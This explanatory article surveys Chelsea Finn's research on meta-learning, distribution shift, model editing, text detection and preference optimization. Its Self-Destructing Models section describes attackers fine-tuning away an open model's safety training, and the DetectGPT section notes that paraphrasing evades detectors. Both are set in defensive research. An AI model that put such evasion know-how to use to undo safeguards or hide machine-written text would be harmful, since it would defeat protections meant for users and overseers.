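# Chelsea Finn's research on adaptable AI models, from meta-learning to preference optimization and robots

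## Learning to adapt to new tasks and new conditions, from 2017

Chelsea Finn is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on machine learning and robotics. Much of her research addresses the tendency of trained models to do badly on tasks and in settings that their training data did not cover. She received her doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, under Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, and her thesis, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, won the Association for Computing Machinery's dissertation award. Her CV lists a research post at Google from 2018 to 2024 and a faculty position at Stanford since 2019. She heads Stanford's IRIS lab, which studies intelligence through robots' interaction with the world, and in 2024 she co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

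### Training a model to be easy to train

A neural network computes its output from its input using a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, engineers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill. With θ for the parameters, L(θ) for the loss and α for the size of the step, the new parameters are

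$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta).$$

Training from scratch repeats this step many thousands of times. Fine-tuning takes a model that already works and uses the same kind of step to train it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. This is fairly reliable with plenty of examples but often isn't with only five, because a large network can fit five examples in many different ways, most of which fail on a new one.

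Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Earlier methods trained a second network to update the model, or gave the model a special memory. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed a method, known as MAML, that adds nothing to the network. It only looks for good starting parameters, and it works with any model that can be trained with gradient descent.

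The procedure has an inner and an outer part. For each task i in a batch, MAML copies θ and makes one gradient step on a handful of that task's examples, which gives adapted parameters θ′ᵢ. It then measures the loss of θ′ᵢ on other examples from the same task. The outer update adds up these after-step losses and changes the original θ so that their sum falls:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

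The adapted copies go in the bin, and only θ carries over to the next round. The awkward part is the derivative, because it has to run back through the inner step. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta'_i),$$

where I is the identity matrix and ∇² stands for the second derivatives, i.e. the curvature of the loss. These take an extra pass through the network to compute. The cheaper first-order version of MAML leaves out the whole bracket and uses the plain gradient at the adapted parameters.

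A toy example with one parameter shows the effect of the outer update. Task A has the loss ½θ², so its best θ is 0. Task B has the loss ½·9(θ − 10)², so its best θ is 10 and its curvature is nine times task A's. Let α be 0.1. Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of these two losses. The sum is lowest where θ + 9(θ − 10) = 0, which gives θ = 9. This is close to task B's best value because the same error in θ adds nine times as much loss on task B as on task A.

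Now suppose each task gets one gradient step before it is scored. On task A, the step moves θ to 0.9θ, a tenth of the way to the optimum. On task B, the step shrinks the distance θ − 10 to 0.1(θ − 10), which is nine tenths of the way. The losses after the step are 0.405θ² and 0.045(θ − 10)², and their sum is lowest at θ = 1. MAML therefore starts near task A's optimum, because one step covers little of the distance to that optimum but most of the distance to task B's.

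| Method | Settles at θ = | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 9 | 45 | 32.85 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 11.25 |
| MAML | 1 | 365 | 4.05 |

Before adaptation, the MAML start performs terribly, but after one step it is better than the joint start by a factor of eight. First-order MAML falls between the two because it drops the bracketed term that distinguishes the tasks (0.9 for A, 0.1 for B). Tasks whose curvature differs ninefold are a hard case for this shortcut, but on real image tasks it seems to reduce performance very little.

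The main image test was MiniImagenet, where the model must sort pictures into five classes not used in training, after seeing one or five labelled pictures of each. Guessing would score 20%. Finn and colleagues reported 48.7% for MAML with one picture per class and 63.1% with five. Fine-tuning a conventionally trained network gave 28.9% and 49.8%, and matching networks, a method specific to classification, gave 43.6% and 55.3%. First-order MAML, which drops the second derivatives and so speeds up the network computation by roughly a third, scored 48.1% and 63.2%, well within the full method's margin of error. On the five-class version of Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, MAML reached 98.7% and 99.9%. The best earlier method had scored 98.4% and 99.6% on a different split of the data, so the Omniglot results are weak evidence about which method is better.

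Much of the method's appeal was that it also worked outside image classification. Given five points from a sine curve, a MAML-trained network could fill in the rest of the curve, including stretches with no points. A network with conventional pretraining on the same family of curves could not, because no single function fits them all. In simulation, a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" learned to run in a new direction or at a new speed within a few gradient steps. Conventional pretraining sometimes did worse on these running tasks than random starting parameters.

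### Fast learning or good features

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether MAML finds parameters from which a network can quickly reorganise itself, as the phrase "fast adaptation" in the MAML paper's title suggests. They trained a network with MAML as usual, then froze every layer except the last at test time, so that the inner step could change only that layer. The last layer, which uses the network's internal features to choose among classes, has to change because output number three may mean "frog" in one task and "car" in the next. On MiniImagenet, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five, so changing the earlier layers had contributed little to adaptation.

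Comparing the network's internal activity before and after the inner step supported the same conclusion. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the network's body scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. Raghu and colleagues then built a simpler algorithm, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which restricts the inner step to the last layer in training as well. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImagenet, trained 1.7 times as fast per iteration and did at least as well on three simulated control tasks.

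This finding considerably weakens the original explanation of why MAML works, but it matters little for the algorithm itself, because the reported accuracies still hold and the outer loop still produces the features. Finn and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in the 2017 paper, writing that a broadly useful internal representation might need only slight changes, mostly in the top layer.

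The feature-reuse result is also limited because its test tasks came from the same dataset as its training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites work on BOIL, a variant that does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the body and leaving the last layer unchanged. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks came from a different dataset. So reusing old features seems to work better only when the new tasks resemble the old ones.

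Large pretrained models now handle much of the adaptation to new tasks that meta-learning was designed for. A model trained on a broad slice of the internet already has reusable features, and it can often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without a gradient step. This is roughly what one would expect if Raghu and colleagues are right that MAML's accuracy comes from good features, since features learned another way should work as well. Finn's teaching fits this shift, as her homepage last lists her Stanford course on multi-task and meta-learning for autumn 2023, while her course on deep reinforcement learning ran in 2025 and 2026. But meta-learning carried over into MEND, a tool for editing language models, and the publication list at Stanford University includes a 2023 paper on meta-learning for keeping language models up to date and a 2025 tutorial on meta-reinforcement learning.

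### Distribution shift and WILDS

MAML needs a few labelled examples of the new task, but often none are available. A hospital may install a model trained on other hospitals' slides, or a robot may enter a room unlike those in its training data, and the model has to work as it is. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

By 2020 researchers had many methods for making models robust to such shifts, but they had tested most of them on artificial examples, such as recoloured digits or a switch from cartoons to photographs. *WILDS* (2020), led by Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Finn was one of its senior authors, along with Levine and Percy Liang.

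Every example in WILDS belongs to a domain, such as a particular camera, hospital, country or author. In some of the datasets, the test domains are absent from training, so the score measures how well the model generalises to, for example, a new hospital. In others, training and test share the same domains, but the score is for the group on which the model does worst instead of the average. Several datasets combine the two. The table gives the scores of standard training, which minimises the average loss. Each row has its own metric, and higher is better.

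| Dataset | Task | What the test measures | Ordinary conditions | Under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Spot tumour in a tissue image | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New lab batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's assay results | New molecular scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 |
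| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photos | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Flag toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
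| Py150 | Complete Python code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

iWildCam, in the first row, has photos of 182 species from 323 cameras, and no camera appears in both training and test. The score (macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones) drops from 47.0 on new photos from familiar cameras to 31.0 on photos from unfamiliar ones. Camelyon17, in the second row, has tissue images from five hospitals, one of which is held out for the final test. Accuracy falls from 93.2% to 70.3% at that hospital, though repeated training runs differed by several points. Some of the gap may also exist because the test hospital's slides are harder, since the two scores come from different hospitals. This is less of a concern for iWildCam, because its many cameras were split at random.

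Koh and colleagues ran three well-known robustness methods on the benchmark. CORAL encourages the network's internal features to have the same statistics in every domain. IRM trains features so that the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO trains on whichever domain currently has the highest loss. On Camelyon17, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, all below the 70.3% of standard training. On iWildCam, CORAL improved slightly on standard training, from 31.0 to 32.8, while IRM fell to 15.1. The one clear success was on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised the worst group's score from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average.

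This result was disappointing for the field, but I would not assume it holds for all real shifts. The WILDS team chose datasets because standard models did badly on them, and left out several real shifts that caused no substantial drop in performance, including changes of weather and location in one driving dataset. The benchmark does show that success on artificial shifts was a poor guide to success on the real shifts it includes.

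The gap has persisted since pretrained image models arrived. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard Camelyon17 recipe and got 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals, against 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. That recipe is old, but CLIP, a 2021 model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, also has trouble. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes CLIP's accuracy on WILDS tasks without further training as notably low.

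Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that fine-tuning CLIP improves performance on familiar data but often worsens it elsewhere. In their ImageNet experiments, ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the features they could identify in the original model, whereas the networks in the MAML experiments barely changed. Penalties that hold the model close to its starting point reduce the damage. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that one such penalty consistently improved robustness on FMoW across changes of place and time. These results cover CLIP and smaller networks, so they don't show how the largest models of late 2026 would do.

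### Correcting a model in words

Models often fail under a shift because they rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but that they shouldn't rely on. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Finn gave the example of a bird classifier. Some species mostly appear in forests and others on water, so a model can score well by recognising the background, but it then fails on a forest bird near a lake.

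The usual remedies need people to label the background in image after image. Finn's project for AI2050, a fellowship programme of Schmidt Sciences, draws on how a teacher corrects a student. Its hypothesis, according to AI2050's *Chelsea Finn*, is that a small amount of information aimed at a model's "misconceptions" could make it more robust. In the bird example, a person would tell the model to ignore trees, and the correction would apply to every image.

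*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024, with Finn as senior author) does this for image classifiers. The user sees images of one class, with the model's correct answers on the left and its mistakes on the right, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then scores how well each image matches the phrase, and a threshold splits the images into two groups. The interface shows the split and a score for how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct answers, so the user can improve the wording.

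Retraining is automatic. The system splits the training images of that class in the same way, into a set D₁ that matches the phrase and a set D₂ that doesn't, and minimises

$$\max\big(L(\theta, D_1),\; L(\theta, D_2)\big).$$

Only the last layer of the network changes. A model that does well only on birds with trees behind them still has a high loss on the rest, so training discourages the model from relying on trees without explicitly requiring it to ignore them.

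Lee and colleagues gave the system to 26 people without machine-learning expertise, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The researchers measured accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately, e.g. land birds in front of water. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with altered backgrounds, this accuracy rose from 63.4% with standard training to 69.8% with the system. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, it rose from 31.1% to 83.7%. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image, reached 81.3% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA.

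The six-point gain on Waterbirds came with a much larger drop in average accuracy over all the images, from 96.0% to 84.1%. The 69.8% also counts only each participant's best phrase, picked by its worst-group accuracy after retraining. Someone using Clarify on a new problem would have no group labels to pick with. The CelebA result is much more convincing, with average accuracy falling by only about two points.

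The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in a thousand classes, and found 31 spurious correlations that they believe nobody had reported before. For instance, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points and raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, so the model still gets most of those images wrong.

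Finn told AI2050 that a model corrected with "ignore trees" might develop a new misconception, and that her group had not quite got to repeated rounds of correction. Clarify also needs a person who can describe the failure in words, and it needs CLIP to recognise what those words refer to. Lee and colleagues name medical imaging as a field that CLIP covers poorly. The Camelyon17 gap probably comes mostly from differences in how hospitals stain their slides. Few users could describe such a difference, and CLIP might well not recognise the description.

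## Editing language models and detecting their text, 2021 to 2023

Clarify corrects a flaw that causes many errors, but a language model's fault can be as small as one outdated fact. A model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the UK's prime minister long after Boris Johnson took over. Retraining a large model to fix one name is far too expensive. Fine-tuning it on the single corrected answer is cheaper, but the model tends to overfit. It may change its answers to unrelated questions, or give the old name again when someone rewords the question.

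The goal of model editing is to change one piece of a trained model's behaviour without changing the rest. Eric Mitchell, a graduate student who later co-wrote the DPO paper with Finn, did much of the Stanford work on it. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets three main tests for an edit. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer to the corrected question. It is general if the model also gives that answer to rephrasings, such as "Who is the UK PM?". It is local if answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, stay the same. The paper's "edit success" score averages accuracy over the corrected question and its rephrasings, so it measures both success and generality.

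### MEND

The method in that paper, MEND, starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the correction would use. A small extra network, the editor, turns this gradient into a more targeted update. This is difficult because the gradient is so large. A typical layer multiplies a list of inputs u by a matrix of weights W. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16,777,216 entries, and so does its gradient. Even a simple editor that took the whole gradient as input would need about 2 × 4,096³ parameters, or 137 billion, which is more than any of the models Mitchell and colleagues wanted to edit had.

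MEND gets round this with a fact about how the gradient arises. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss in only one way: it multiplies input uⱼ and adds the result to output i. Write δᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to output i. By the chain rule, the slope for that weight is δᵢuⱼ, so for one example the whole gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

This is an outer product, in effect a multiplication table with δ down the side and u along the top. All 16.8 million entries follow from 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, a saving of 2,048 times. (A sentence contains many tokens, i.e. words or pieces of words. MEND treats each token separately and adds up the results.)

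To make an edit, MEND runs the model on the question and the new answer and records u and δ at each layer it may change. The editor takes in both vectors and puts out altered versions, ũ and δ̃. The new weights are

$$W' = W - \alpha\, \tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^\top,$$

where α is a step size that MEND also learns. At the start of its training, the editor returns its inputs unchanged, so it begins as plain fine-tuning and improves from there. This matters a good deal: when the researchers gave the editor a random start instead, success on a small text-generating model fell from 86% to 27%.

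The editor trains on thousands of practice edits. After each one, MEND checks the edited model on a rephrased question x′ with the new answer y′, and on an unrelated input x₀. The loss is

$$L = 0.1 \cdot \big[-\log p_{\text{edited}}(y' \mid x')\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x_0)\big).$$

The bracketed expression gets smaller as the edited model gives the new answer more probability. The KL term measures how much the model's probabilities on the unrelated input have changed, and is zero if they haven't. Like MAML, MEND trains on the loss measured after the update. But it needs no second derivatives, because training changes only the editor, not the original model.

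The table gives edit success on the largest models that Mitchell and colleagues tried.

| Model | Parameters | Task | Fine-tuning | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Continue a Wikipedia passage | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Continue a Wikipedia passage | 80% | 88% |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | Answer questions | 58% | 88% |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | Answer questions | 87% | 89% |

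An earlier learned editor scored 4% or less on all four. On GPT-J, MEND also damaged the model's predictions on other text only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. But on the 11-billion-parameter model, MEND beat fine-tuning by only two points and neither method caused measurable damage, so that result gives little reason to train an editor at all.

Early results also showed problems with editing. On a much smaller model, the success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125 edits at once. For 25 edits, the, paper's text gives 96% but its table gives 89%. After one model was edited to answer that López Obrador was the president of Mexico, it also gave his name for the vice president.

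### SERAC

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, responded to both problems by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their system, SERAC, stores the edits as a list of text. When a question comes in, a small classifier estimates how likely each stored edit is to be relevant. If the best match reaches 50%, a second small network answers using the question and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers. The researchers reasoned that a gradient carries little information about which other questions an edit should affect, whereas a classifier can compare the edit with the question directly. Edits in a list also can't overwrite one another. With 75 edits, SERAC's performance had barely declined, while MEND was close to complete failure. SERAC's drawbacks are that the list grows with every edit and that the two small networks need a set of example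 edits for training.

The same paper tested whether an edit carries over to a fact's logical consequences. A model edited to reflect that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister should also correctly answer which country Johnson is prime minister of, and should label "Theresa May is the UK PM" as false. With ten edits, MEND scored 82% when the test contained only rephrasings and 48% when it included such implied facts. SERAC scored 99% and 91%. Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from its classifier, which missed about one in seven of the harder questions that an edit should have affected.

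### How editing has held up

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that the usual tests had greatly overstated the success of editing. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. These tests relied on "teacher forcing", which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens even if it would have written something else. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have started with the wrong first name is still given "Horacio" before it is scored on "Coppola". The tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so they missed any errors after that point.

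Yang and colleagues let the models write until they stopped on their own, and had another language model judge the whole answer. They used questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously got wrong. With one edit at a time, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the older style of testing. MEND's success rate fell from 94% to 33%. With 1,000 edits in a row, the average dropped to about 10%, and MEND scored zero even on the older, more lenient test.

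Some of these failures were only partial. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name over and over. The edit had put the fact into the model, but the answer was still unusable. SERAC was not among the six methods. GRACE also keeps its edits outside the original weights, which protects the model but doesn't guarantee that the edits work. After 1,000 edits, it left unrelated answers intact but got only about 2% of the edited questions right.

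Editing a model's weights can also degrade the model as a whole. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with older methods, which find and rewrite the weights tied to a fact, lose almost all general language ability within about 4,000 edits. The fix it proposes lasted for at least 20,877 edits. In *Beyond Local Edits* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the standard checks for side effects miss a wider drift in what the model knows because they cover only a limited set of related facts. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in models that handle both images and text had already dropped sharply by 50 edits.

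Wanli Yang's group followed its criticism with a proposed fix in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They argue that fine-tuning had looked bad because researchers finished training the model on each edit before starting the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one fine-tuning method's success rate from 75% to nearly 100% on Llama-3-8B. Their own method, LocFT-BF, also trains in small batches and changes only a small part of the network. They report 99.8% success for 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model, although success on rephrased questions was only 57.6%. The method has to keep the earlier edits and train on them again when new ones arrive.

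The most convincing improvement of 2026 is CrispEdit, because it comes from a separate group and uses the stricter kind of test. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, fine-tune the model only in directions that hardly affect its general abilities. If Δ is a small change to the parameters, the damage on general text is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where H describes the curvature of the loss. Take two invented parameters, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.00005. CrispEdit estimates the curvature from Wikipedia text, removes the high-curvature part of every gradient step and trains with what remains.

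The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits from a standard question-answering set. Some prompts have task instructions before the question, and others contain only the question.

| Method | Edit success, with instructions | Edit success, question alone | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
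| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

After 3,000 edits with MEND, the model scored 22.9% on a test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing, though MEND's designers had tried far fewer edits. CrispEdit left general abilities nearly intact, but a fifth of its edits failed when the question came with instructions, and over two fifths failed when it didn't. On two other datasets, CrispEdit's success rates without instructions were only 38% and 28%.

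LocFT-BF's 69.5% is also well below the 99% that its developers reported for the same model and dataset. Each group ran the comparison that favours its own method, and the gap remains unexplained, so the 99% warrants some caution. In September 2026, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* still described existing editors as either limited to memorising simple facts or unable to prevent damage as edits accumulate.

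### DetectGPT

In *DetectGPT* (2023), Mitchell, Lee and colleagues used a language model's probabilities to recognise text that the model had written. A model assigns every passage x a probability p(x), whose logarithm is negative and closer to zero for more likely passages. A simple detector flags any passage with a high log-probability, but plain human prose can score high too.

DetectGPT compares the passage with slightly reworded versions of itself. A second model, T5, blanks out about 15% of the words, two at a time, and fills the gaps with words of its own. DetectGPT repeats this up to 100 times and computes

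$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x}),$$

where x̃ stands for the reworded versions. A language model tends to produce wording that it rates as especially likely, so almost any change lowers the probability and d is large. People choose their words for other reasons. Changes to their text may raise or lower the probability, and d stays near zero.

Here is an invented example with four rewordings of each passage:

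| Passage | log p(x) | Reworded versions | Their average | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | −210 | −219, −224, −221, −220 | −221 | 11 |
| Human-written | −205 | −203, −210, −204, −207 | −206 | 1 |

The simple detector would rank this pair incorrectly because the human passage has the higher log-probability, but DetectGPT ranks it correctly. In practice, DetectGPT also divides d by the spread of the reworded scores, which gives about 5.1 and 0.3 here.

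Mitchell and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written passage a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. Averaged over five models, the gains were much smaller, from 0.87 to 0.92 on Wikipedia-style text and from 0.96 to 0.97 on short stories. On news articles by GPT-3, a detector trained on examples of machine text reached 0.92, higher than DetectGPT's 0.84.

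DetectGPT needs the log-probabilities of the model that may have written the text, which many companies don't provide. Using a different model's probabilities worked less well. DetectGPT is also slow because it has to create and score many rewordings of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removes the repeated scoring by using the probability of each token in its context, and *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities so that such detectors can work with proprietary models. Rewriting remains a weakness. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced nearly a quarter of the machine text, AUROC was still above 0.8, but they cite other work in which paraphrasing evaded detectors.

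The most serious problem in practice is false accusations. An AUROC of 0.95 still means that if one human-written and one machine-written text are picked at random, the detector ranks them wrongly about one time in twenty. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 80 machine-written essays and 45 that students wrote themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that other detectors were biased against non-native speakers. A detector's score can justify a closer look at an essay, but it isn't proof that a machine wrote it.

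DetectGPT and both follow-ups predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is uncertain how well this approach works on text from those models. DetectGPT's own results give some reason for concern, since its AUROC on Wikipedia-style text fell from 0.99 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. Mitchell and colleagues were more hopeful, suggesting that training on human feedback might make a model's writing less like human writing, but their experiments don't settle the matter.

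### Self-Destructing Models

Dual use, the capacity of a technology to serve both helpful and harmful ends, is especially hard to control in models whose weights anyone can download. Licences depend on enforcement, access limits fail once the weights leak (as happened with Meta's Llama), and users can fine-tune a model's safety training away. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, with Finn as senior author, proposed a further defence. They aimed to train a model so that adapting it to a chosen harmful task would be no easier than starting from scratch, while keeping it useful for other work.

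Their method is close to MAML with one sign reversed. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop then changes the starting parameters θ to reduce

$$L_{\text{desired}}(\theta) - \text{average of } L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k),$$

where θₖ are the parameters after k steps of the attack. The minus sign favours a start from which the attack works badly, and the first term keeps the model good at the desired task.

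Henderson and colleagues tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a set of professional biographies. They wanted the model to be able to learn to identify a person's profession but not the person's gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings, each for up to 1,000 steps. Even so, the blocked model did about as badly on gender as an untrained network given the same examples, and it could still identify professions. An older technique, which removes the harmful information without simulating fine-tuning, gave no protection.

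This shows that blocking is possible in a small case, but it is weak evidence about large open models. The defender has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The experiment covered one pair of tasks and only attackers with little data, who might succeed by collecting more. The blocked model had also trained on the profession task during blocking, so its good score there doesn't show that it would adapt well to other useful tasks. Henderson and colleagues left larger models and attackers with other training methods to future work. MEND's record under harder tests is a good reason not to assume the protection would carry over.

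## Training on human preferences without a reward model, 2023 to 2026

Model editing requires someone to write down the right answer, and blocking a harmful task requires data for that task. Much of what people want from a language model is harder to specify. Most people can pick the better of two summaries, but few could define a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on such choices. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Finn co-authored in 2023, uses the same choices without a separate reward model.

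### The pipeline that DPO shortens

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train a pretrained model on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, is trained on these choices to score answers. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

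The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards r,

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is only reliable on answers like those that people compared. Left alone, the language model would drift towards odd answers that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore charges it for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, the aim is

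$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term, which MEND also used, measures how much the model changes, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. RLHF takes a lot of computation because it trains more than one large network and generates text throughout the last stage. PPO is also hard to tune.

### Deriving the loss

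*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on human preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell were equal first authors, and Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Finn supervised the work. Rafailov derived the objective, and Mitchell wrote the first implementation.

The derivation starts from the penalised objective above. For one prompt, maximising it is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over the model's answers. Now define

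$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible model: the reference model, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

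Here is an invented case with three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The last column contains the rewards again, each lowered by the same 0.77, which is log Z. In general, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

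With real text nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π*. Write ρ(y) for an answer's log-ratio, log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

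$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

This explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. A language model and its reference together give each answer a score, equal to β times the log-ratio of their probabilities for that answer, with no extra network. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Equivalent reward functions can differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the best model.

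When training starts, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios for a pair of answers are 0, the implied preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then brings the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −1, the model gives the preferred answer 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected one 0.37 times. With β = 0.1, the paper's default, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the implied preference rises to σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss falls to 0.554.

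The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 would give the same loss as any other pair with a difference of 3, although the preferred answer would be 55 times less likely than at the start of training.

### The 2023 experiments

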